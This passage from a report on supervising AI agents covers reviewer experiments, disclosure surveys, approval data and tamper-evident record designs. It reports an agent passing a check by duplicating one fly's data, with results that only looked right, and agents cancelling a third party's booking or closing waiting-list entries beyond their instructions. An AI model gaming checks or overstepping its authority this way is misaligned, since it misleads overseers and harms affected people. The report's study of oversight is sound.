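Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the participants usually had all the evidence they needed. The radiologists, for example, could look at the mammogram again. Real reviewers may open a file months later and find the source gone, so the results probably overstate how well they perform. Experimenters also tend to include far more errors than ordinary work contains, which keeps participants more alert.

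Other differences favour real reviewers. They may have days instead of minutes, and more reason to care about the outcome. An appeals officer starts with a complaint, so she knows where to look. Mrs Ellis would say that she cannot wash or dress without her daughter's help, and the officer could call the daughter. Checking one disputed statement is much easier than finding an unknown error among 82 answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the social worker's routine check in February than about the appeal in December.

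The few longer studies are more useful for predicting how oversight will change. People paid less attention to permission warnings over three weeks, and within months the Polish doctors appear to have lost some of their ability to find growths. But the orthopaedic handovers were still better after a year and a half, so good habits can last. In all of these cases, people stayed in their jobs or passed patients to colleagues they could speak to.

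To test the harder case, researchers could give three groups of reviewers the same disputed decision with different materials. One group would have only the final form, another would also have the recording, and a third would have the form and ten minutes with the person who wrote it. Repeating the test after a day and after nine months would show how much the writer still remembered. Judges with access to all the materials would decide the right outcome in advance. Comparing the recording with the conversation would be especially useful to a council, because it has only weeks to decide whether to keep the recording, and the writer may leave at any time.

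## Observation of AI agents in use and of their documentation

Unlike researchers running an experiment, someone who supervises an agent at work does not already know which answers are wrong, and may first have to work out what a mistake would look like. Passi and Singh studied how people do this in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could carry out ordinary research tasks by methods that scientists would accept. They gave the agents repeatable tasks, then examined the outputs, traces and logs.

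### A correct result from the wrong method

One task used video of fruit flies, recorded while a small light went on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule for such data is to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the range the team had set for a correct answer, so anyone who checked only the file would have passed it. But when the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies and duplicated one fly's data to stand for all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

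Suppose five flies have average speeds of 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 millimetres per second. The group average is 12, which is also the third fly's speed. The agent therefore passes the test by using only the third fly, though it would have failed with the fifth. But its file doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before claiming that the light affects them.

This is an example of the gap between goal, plan and execution that Passi and Singh describe. An agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan, which it often revises along the way. In the fly task the goal was clear and the agent went wrong in execution, so a scientist who had approved a sensible plan would still have received a bad analysis. In the Ellis case the problem began earlier, with the loose instruction, and a manager shown a plan that named the waiting lists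 could have caught it.

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its result. *Control* means being able to direct its work, for instance by limiting the tools and data it may use. *Intervention* means stepping in soon enough to pause, correct or undo something. The first two resemble what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two resemble what they call causal power.

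Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh found that builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control. They suggest this is because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

### Checking afterwards, during and before

The team discovered the substituted fly by auditing the run afterwards, which required experts who knew the laboratory's rule and were willing to reopen a result that had already passed. Asking the agent to explain itself would have been quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An audit also comes after the agent has acted, which matters much more when the agent has cancelled a service than when it has run a practice analysis.

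Live monitoring can catch a failure sooner, but the reviewer has to interpret the record while the agent is still adding to it. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few important cues instead of everything the agent does. In their example, an agent had to label when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on a graph should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, Ryo can tell at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

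The same graph would not reveal another error he described. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible. A cue like this reveals only the kinds of failure it was designed for. Ryo was also checking benchmark data, not a running agent, so the example shows what a good cue looks like but not whether people would spot it in time.

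A running count of closed entries by type might be a useful cue for the council. A manager who saw "occupational therapy waiting list: 14" would have a reason to stop the agent, even without reading its log.

The team steered the agent before it started, through its instructions. They argued about how much of the scientific method to include. A short prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the rest to the agent. A long prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that the team would be testing its own instructions more than the agent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt, which cost more to run.

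A council can write long instructions without worrying that they make the task too easy, but someone has to anticipate what could go wrong. The manager could have written "leave all waiting lists alone" only after realising that the agent might change them.

These are a few cases from one laboratory, so they cannot show how often such failures occur. It was also the scientists' job to look for faults. In most workplaces nobody would reopen a file that had passed its check, and the duplicated fly would probably have gone unnoticed.

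### One action from permission to challenge

People outside such a laboratory depend on what developers and researchers publish. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo examined 63 public documents to see how much a reader could learn about how agents are supervised. They asked whether a reader could follow one action through all seven stages of the path that the Ellis case illustrated earlier.

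One of their settings is airline customer service. In an invented example, Daniel asks an airline's AI agent to "move our trip to Friday". The booking also covers his sister Ana, who has to work on Friday. The agent cancels both tickets and buys new ones.

| Stage | Question about this action | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Could Daniel authorise a change to Ana's ticket? | His login gives access to both tickets, and nobody asks Ana |
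| Action | Which step had the consequence? | A summary reads "trip updated" and leaves out the cancellation |
| Trace | What links Daniel's request to the change? | The log contains the booking command but not his words |
| Checkpoint | Who could stop the agent before it cancelled? | Daniel sees "Shall I proceed?" without names or prices |
| Validation | What separate evidence confirms that the change is right? | The same model checks its own summary |
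| Recovery | What can the airline restore? | It has sold the old seats and can only offer compensation |
| Contestation | How can Ana challenge the change? | She has no reference for it, and her complaint joins general feedback |

Better logging would help with the third row and might help an investigator with other rows. Ana would still not have her seat back or know whom to ask. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a system can therefore be highly observable without anyone being answerable for it. For privacy reasons, they do not recommend keeping every detail.

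### What the 63 documents disclose

Shi and DiFranzo marked a function as present only if a document described it explicitly and in enough detail to show its role. A general promise of human review counted as partial unless the document made clear when the review took place and which actions it covered. A checker had to be separate from the part of the system that acted, or use meaningfully different evidence. Retrying a failed task alone did not count as recovery.

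| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Tools through which it acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

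Three rows add up to 62 because Shi and DiFranzo judged that the function did not apply to one document. The only clear account of contestation came from a work on designing AI systems in general, so no document about a particular agent clearly explained how an affected person could challenge the agent's actions.

The contrast depends heavily on the strict standard. If partial descriptions also count, 55 documents cover tools, 46 cover checkpoints, 40 cover recovery and 29 cover contestation. Most writers evidently knew these functions mattered but did not explain how they worked. The strict count is more relevant to someone in Ana's position, because she can't learn whom to contact from a document that only mentions "human review".

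Shi and DiFranzo purposively selected documents that described agents in useful detail, so the sample does not represent agents in general. It includes 46 research papers, and there is little reason for a paper that introduces a test for agents to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, but they are few and varied. One person did the main coding without a second coder, so the study does not show how far another reader would agree. Companies may also have controls that they do not disclose, and even a well-described control may not work.

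Zhu and Cai found a similar imbalance in their review. The evidence they examined was more convincing about new ways for agents to act than about recovery, authorisation or independent verification. The two reviews cite several of the same papers, so this is only partly separate confirmation.

### What makers disclose about their products

Products might be better documented than research systems. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each, including how users can monitor the agent, which actions need approval and whether there is an emergency stop. They relied on public material and correspondence with the companies, and did not test whether the controls worked.

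No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17 per cent), including 135 of the 240 entries related to safety (56 per cent). Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than of its underlying model.

The Index records "none found" when a search turned up nothing and "none" when the researchers confirmed that a feature was missing. A buyer who reads "none found" for a stop button or a log should ask the supplier, because the feature may exist without public documentation. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

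Two other findings are relevant to the later stages of the action path. Most of the agents do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI, so a person in Ana's position might not know that an agent had changed her booking. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that buys a second product to check the first may get the same model, with the same weaknesses, in both.

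How much supervision a product allows also varies with its type. The Index uses a five-level scale of autonomy based on the user's role, from operator at level 1 to approver at level 4 and observer at level 5. The AI Agent Index website places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 while someone designs them, and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. The employee who sets up a business agent may therefore see much more of its behaviour than the colleagues who later depend on it.

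### How often users approve and interrupt

Disclosed controls matter only if people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the largest-scale data on this, from sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt it during a turn, the stretch of work from when it starts until it next stops.

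| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, as users gain experience. That is plausible and would be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. It classified 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

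The experienced group is also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before that point. The difference between the groups therefore does not show how a typical user changes with practice.

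How often users interrupt an agent does not show what they missed. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of 1,000 turns and its user interrupts 90 of them. Those 90 turns could include all of the mistakes or none. To find out, someone would have to examine the turns the user did not interrupt.

Approval rates are similarly ambiguous. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. If 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have approved the same share. The figure is consistent with experiments on approval fatigue, but it can't establish that these users had stopped reading the requests.

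Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent of those for highly complex ones, where a mistake might be harder to find. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 calls (0.8 per cent) appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. Anthropic could not see whether some of them were tests, or whether anyone reviewed the results later.

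Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent. Its own model classified the data, and privacy limits kept its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The research on fatigue gives that argument some support, but the usage data do not show that watching and interrupting catches more mistakes than approving each action does.

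Claude Code has since gained an "auto mode" as an alternative to asking people to click "OK" every few steps. Willison considers it an improvement, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of the cases he discusses.

### A company that doubled its output

When agents produce more work, someone has to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code.

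The developers reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase, and He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate of its effect, about 1.5 times. The changes also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

The total volume of pull requests tripled, because the company also had more people writing code. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

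| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than their percentage of the total, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier review rate applied in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

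Two common signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The invented figures below illustrate why these results do not show that review stayed as careful as before, or that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
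| Faulty ones among them | 50 | 100 |
| Faulty ones that reviewers stop | 30 | 20 |
| Faulty ones merged | 20 | 80 |
| Faults someone later notices and reverts | 10 | 20 |
| Faults still in the program | 10 | 60 |
| Merge rate | 97% | 99% |
| Reverts as a share of merged changes | 1% | 1% |

In this example, reviewers used to stop 60 per cent of faulty changes and now stop 20 per cent, yet the merge and revert rates both look healthy. The merge rate partly measures how strict reviewers are, so lenient reviewing raises it. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, and people who read less of the code may notice fewer. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, or discover it only after a study has ended. At this company, the use of AI rose most steeply after November 2025, which left only a few months for slow problems to appear.

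The real data contain only a hint of this. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a large increase in new faults.

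Other evidence also favours the company. The automated reviewers may have caught many errors that people would previously have caught. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review and received slightly more comments. The decline in review therefore affected changes across the company, not just those written by AI. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

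The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or the writing, which makes the study more independent than Anthropic's. However, the company itself labelled which changes were AI-written, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because its data is private. It also gave developers AI tools without spending limits, which few organisations are likely to match.

Public code offers a partial comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, which suggests it came from a small number of very productive people. Among contributors the paper calls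 "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review.

Software is relatively easy to oversee, because developers can run tests and restore an earlier version. A council has no such test to catch a form that wrongly describes someone as independent. Its nearest equivalent to the revert rate is the number of successful appeals, which could stay flat simply because people like Mrs Ellis never see their forms. He and his colleagues advise organisations to set targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. For the council, that could mean reporting how many forms someone checked against the recording before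 the tool deleted it.

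## Technical designs for records that follow an action across systems

To explain one letter to Mrs Ellis, the appeals officer must gather records that several organisations file under different numbers. Engineers have methods for linking such records and detecting whether anyone has altered them. Most come from ordinary software, and few organisations have tried them on AI agents.

### A shared number

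A click on a shopping website may pass through dozens of programs before a page appears. Engineers use *distributed tracing* to find out which program failed. The first program creates a random number, and every later program writes it in its log and passes it on. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common format called Trace Context in 2020. The format consists mainly of a 32-character identifier that stays the same throughout and a 16-character identifier for the step that made the latest request.

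This table follows the letter, with shortened, invented identifiers.

| Step on 20 March | Who holds the log | Trace | Step | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters the refusal | Council | 7f3a | 01 | |
| The agent starts work | Agent's supplier | 7f3a | 02 | 01 |
| A language model drafts the letter | Model provider | 7f3a | 03 | 02 |
| The letter joins the print queue | Print contractor | 7f3a | 04 | 02 |
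| The waiting-list entry closes | Council | 7f3a | 05 | 02 |

If the letter carried the number 7f3a, the officer could ask all four organisations for their matching entries. She would see in the last column that the closure came from the agent's run, so she would know to look for the agent's instruction.

The assessment form is missing from the table because the social worker copied its text by hand in February, and copying and pasting doesn't carry over a trace number. The council would have to put a lasting reference on the form. An agent that handles hundreds of refusals in one run also needs a separate number for each client, or Mrs Ellis's trace would include everyone else's letters. Engineers often record only a sample of requests and delete the records within weeks, which is enough to find a slow program but not to answer an appeal nine months later.

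### A map of where the letter came from

A trace shows the order of events but not what each step relied on. For that, the W3C has a second standard, PROV, which dates from 2013. It describes provenance as a graph of *entities* (things such as a form), *activities* (such as writing a letter) and *agents*, which in PROV can be people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility. Standard verbs link them. In the Ellis case, the graph would include these links:

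- The letter *was generated by* the drafting step, which *used* the panel's refusal and the manager's instruction.
- The drafting step *was associated with* the AI agent, which *acted on behalf of* the manager.
- The refusal *was generated by* the panel's meeting, which *used* the form.
- The form *was generated by* the summarising step, which *used* the transcript.

The officer can follow these links back from the letter to the transcript. If the council deletes the text of the transcript, it could keep the transcript's place in the graph and record when and under what rule it deleted the text. The officer would then know that a source had existed and why she can't have it.

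*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to cover an AI agent's prompts, model calls, responses and tools. Investigators can also search its graph forwards for everything that depended on a faulty step. If the council learned that one version of the note-taking model dropped conditions, it could find every refusal that relied on a form from that version, including those of people who never appealed.

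Souza and colleagues demonstrated their prototype software on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer and a bad choice can affect all the layers above. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and they call their evaluation preliminary.

A link in such a graph can also mislead. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes material that influenced a result from material that supports it. The form influenced the panel's refusal, and the transcript influenced the form. But the transcript contained Mrs Ellis's remark about her daughter, so it did not support the word "independent". Software can automatically record that one text went into another, but someone or something must separately judge whether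 the first justifies the second. Until then, the survey's framework treats the link only as a candidate for support.

### Which agent did it

The council's log may attribute the closed entry to "service account 3", which several agents share. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one run. Its first part names the system and its second part names the instance. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the first part should change. The identifier links to information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and any instances that started this one or that it started.

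The last of these would matter if the council's agent had passed the waiting lists to a helper agent. The officer would find the helper's identifier on the closed entry and follow the link to the agent that had given the helper the task.

An identifier is useful only if nobody can fake it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: someone changes an identifier on its way to the recipient, invents one in another organisation's name, or attaches a real one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but the researchers still advise investigators not to rely on identifiers alone. A user can also break the link between two instances by copying the text of one session into another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

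Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where an agent can have a large effect, for instance by contacting people or moving money. An agent that sends refusal letters would qualify.

### Who gave it the power, and for how long

An identifier shows which agent acted but not whether it was allowed to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked digital documents, called tokens. One identifies the person and another the agent. The person signs the third, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two by their hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the text). It can specify what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where others can check whether the person has withdrawn it.

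Suppose the manager signs a token on 12 January that lets the agent send refusal letters and close finance requests until 30 June. On 20 March the agent sends the waiting-list system a request to remove Mrs Ellis. The system confirms that the signature is genuine and the token is still valid, but the token does not permit changes to waiting lists, so the system refuses the request and logs the attempt.

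This works only if the manager's instruction is precise enough for software to enforce, and "close anything still open" is too vague. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn such an instruction into a list of permitted databases and actions, which the manager would review before signing. They acknowledge that people may miss subtle mistakes in the translation, especially in a long list.

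Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let one program act for a person in another, such as when a calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes someone is present to consent and that one program deals directly with one service. An agent, however, may work overnight and pass tasks to other agents. If it uses a manager's login to do so, the log will attribute the agent's actions to the manager. Newer "on-behalf-of" methods give the agent a separate token so that it doesn't have to impersonate the manager. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require systems to check the whole chain of delegations and ensure that nobody passes on more authority than they have.

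The council also has to withdraw permissions. When the manager changes jobs in April, the council should cancel the token or have the successor sign a new one. Withdrawing permissions is easier if the agent never holds the real password. A digital vault can keep the password and give the agent a reference to it, which the council can cancel at any time.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which access to a shared agent continues as long as one independent line of authority remains valid. If the housing department had also authorised the agent, the department could keep using it after the care manager's permission ended. The council would have to make sure that the housing permission did not cover care records.

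Cancelling a token stops later actions but can't recall a letter already sent. In December the officer also needs to know who held authority on 20 March, because it may have changed since. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a versioned record of authority within an organisation, which others can use to check both staff and agents. The officer could then look up the version in force on 20 March.

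### Which version was running

Models, prompts and policies need version numbers. A product's name is not enough to identify the model behind it, because the supplier may change that model. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system's original documentation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a log can contain every command an agent issued but omit the version of the policy that permitted them.

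For each letter, the council could record the exact versions of the model and the manager's instruction, and keep the full text of each instruction in a separate library. This takes little space, since thousands of letters may share one instruction. The officer might not be able to reproduce the letter even with the original model, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. But she could find the other letters written with the same versions of the model and instruction.

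### How a later reader can detect a change

All of these records are much less useful if somebody can quietly rewrite them. A *hash chain* makes rewriting detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the time of the new entry as a four-digit number, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

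Suppose someone later changes the time in the first entry from 18:55 to 19:55, so that the social worker's three-minute check appears to have lasted more than an hour.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form filed, 18:55 | 7 × 0 + 1855 = 1855 | 855 | 955 |
| Care refused, 11:20 | 7 × 855 + 1120 = 7105 | 105 | 805 |
| Letter queued, 16:40 | 7 × 105 + 1640 = 2375 | 375 | 275 |

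The second and third hashes change even though nobody edited those entries. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 955 instead of the stored 855.

It is easy to change a record without changing the toy function's output. For example, changing 18:55 to 08:55 still gives 855. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which computes a 256-bit hash from every character of the record. Nobody has yet found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

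But someone who controls the whole log can change the first entry and then recalculate everything after it. The chain 955, 805, 275 is consistent, and nothing in it shows that another version existed. The change can be detected only if an outside party recorded 375 on the evening of 20 March. From 1995 the company Surety did this by printing a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* every week. A council could send its latest hash to an ombudsman each night without revealing anything about any client. Entries made since the last copy would remain unprotected, so a nightly copy is better than a weekly one.

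To confirm that one old entry belongs to a chain, the reviewer has to work through every entry after it. A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries:

*a* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)  *b* = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)  root = H(*a*, *b*)

In this tree, *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the individual records, and the outside party keeps the root. Suppose the record of the letter is the third entry. The reviewer hashes that record to get *h*₃, and the council supplies *h*₄ and *a*. The reviewer combines *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *b*, combines *a* with *b*, and checks the result against the root.

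This proof needs two extra hashes for four entries, and one more each time the number of entries doubles. A log of a million entries (roughly 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, and the reviewer does not have to see anyone else's record. The method is well established, as public logs of website certificates have used Merkle trees since 2013.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the form was logged with the mistaken word "independent", the chain would preserve the mistake. It also can't show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action has no hash. Outside copies could have exposed later changes to a branch's Horizon data, but not a loss that the software had miscalculated from the start.

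### A minimal decision record

The officer could spend days piecing these records together, even if she obtained all of them. A short record made at the time of each decision could give her the main facts on one page. Six items would cover most of what she needs, alongside a reference number and the versions in use. The table shows these items for two steps of the Ellis case.

| | Assessment form, 3 February | Agent's actions, 20 March |
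|---|---|---|
| What the AI was shown | The transcript of the visit | The refusal, the manager's instruction and a list of open entries |
| What it produced | A completed form | A letter and two closed entries |
| What a person saw and changed | The social worker had the form open for three minutes and corrected a street name | Nobody saw anything before it took effect |
| Who had authority | The social worker, over the text | The panel, over home care; the manager, over the instruction |
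| What was uncertain | How much help her daughter gives | Whether "still open" includes waiting lists |
| Deadline for undoing it | 5 March for a check against the audio | The next post for the letter; the next free appointment for the waiting list |

Software could fill in most of this automatically, but uncertainty is harder to record. A social worker who had noticed the doubt about the daughter's help would have corrected the form, so the uncertainty box would probably have been empty. A language model's estimate of its own confidence is not a dependable substitute. A simple rule would work better for the agent. The software could flag any entry not named in the panel's decision, and on 20 March it would have flagged the waiting list.

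The deadline would be useful before anyone appeals. If an action's effect will soon be permanent and nobody has seen the action, the system could hold it until a person has looked at it.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows part of such a record in a sample log from an email agent. The log records which model wrote the message, the rule that someone must approve it, and the person's response, a request to change the date of an event to 31 October. The officer could therefore tell that the person had asked for a correction as well as clicked a button. However, a language model decided whether the condition for asking the person had been met, so the log also depends on that model's judgement. The agent is an illustration that Cheng and colleagues did not deploy in production or test empirically.

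### What each reader may see

A complete record of Mrs Ellis's case would contain details of her health, her daughter's circumstances and the social worker's working habits. Few people need all of that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends different views for different readers, all tied to the same action identifier and source record. For the council, they might look like this:

| Reader | What they need | What the council can withhold |
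|---|---|---|
| Mrs Ellis | Her form, the actions that affected her, who is responsible and how to object | Security details and other people's private information |
| Appeals officer | The full decision record, and the source if it still exists | Other clients' cases |
| Auditor | Versions, permissions and approvals across many cases | Most names and medical details |
| Supplier's engineer | Technical steps and error messages | The conversation, unless the fault lies there |

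The council has to enforce these views with access controls and should log who opens each record. Redaction takes more planning because blacking out one sentence changes the hash of the whole document. The council can avoid this by hashing each field separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. When it removes the daughter's name from a copy, it replaces the name with that field's hash, and the reader can still check the rest against the original root.

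A reader can work out what a hash covers if there are few possible values. If a field can contain only "independent" or "needs help", the reader can hash both and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the field before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. This also helps with deletion, because the council can destroy a record and its random number but keep the hash, so the rest of the log can still be checked. The hash may still count as personal data if someone can connect it to Mrs Ellis.

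Jenkins and colleagues suggest testing such a design by checking whether each group can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Staff also have an interest in limiting who sees what. A record of how long each social worker looked at a form could help Mrs Ellis's appeal, but a manager could also use it to rank employees by speed, which would encourage the hasty checks it was meant to expose.

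### Standards, prototypes and systems in use

The international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, was close to completion in 2026. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a page from a European standards project, lists the next version as a final draft. The standard covers requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model of the information logs contain. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that work on a European version is under way.

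According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the draft European standard EN 18229-1, which is meant to support the AI Act, refers to ISO/IEC 24970. The draft covers topics including which events to log and how the deployer can monitor a system. None of the logging topics VDE lists concerns appeals by affected people, so a supplier might follow the standard and still produce logs of little use to the officer.

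Work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST had not yet chosen a solution and asked the public how agents can log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to connect those actions to a person's authorisation. The proposed project would start with agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference session in November, reports more than 600 formal responses to NIST and still describes the project as planned.

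Protocols for agents have developed faster. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data, mainly uses OAuth for authorisation. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol for purchases, in which a hash ties the user's signed permission to the contents of one transaction and the protocol returns a receipt. A similar permission for the council's agent would name the client and the entries the agent could close. Payments are easier, though, because a price and a product are much simpler to specify than a decision about care.

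| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trace identifiers | In wide use in ordinary software |
| PROV | A standard since 2013; the extension for AI agents is a prototype |
| Identifiers for each agent instance | A proposal, with limited trials recommended |
| Delegation credentials | OAuth is in wide use; several extensions for agents are proposals |
| Hash chains and Merkle trees | In use for website certificates; rarely reported for agents |

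The last entry is based on the survey by Wang and colleagues, who found few reports of tamper-evident records among the agent systems they reviewed. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. Companies may also protect their logs without publishing the details.

### Whether more records bring more understanding

A fair objection is that more logs will not help an overseer who already has too much to read. The Microsoft studies of agents' traces support this objection, since even a better display did not make reviewers meaningfully more accurate. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed logs can even make matters worse if an organisation uses them to shift the work of checking onto users after it is too late to intervene.

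Researchers have barely tested whether linked, tamper-evident records help someone review a decision. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance, and such a benchmark would test software more than reviewers. In the closest experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people social media images and videos with information about their origin and editing. This information often made people rightly doubt deceptive material, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some also disbelieved honest material. They tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the truth of what it described.

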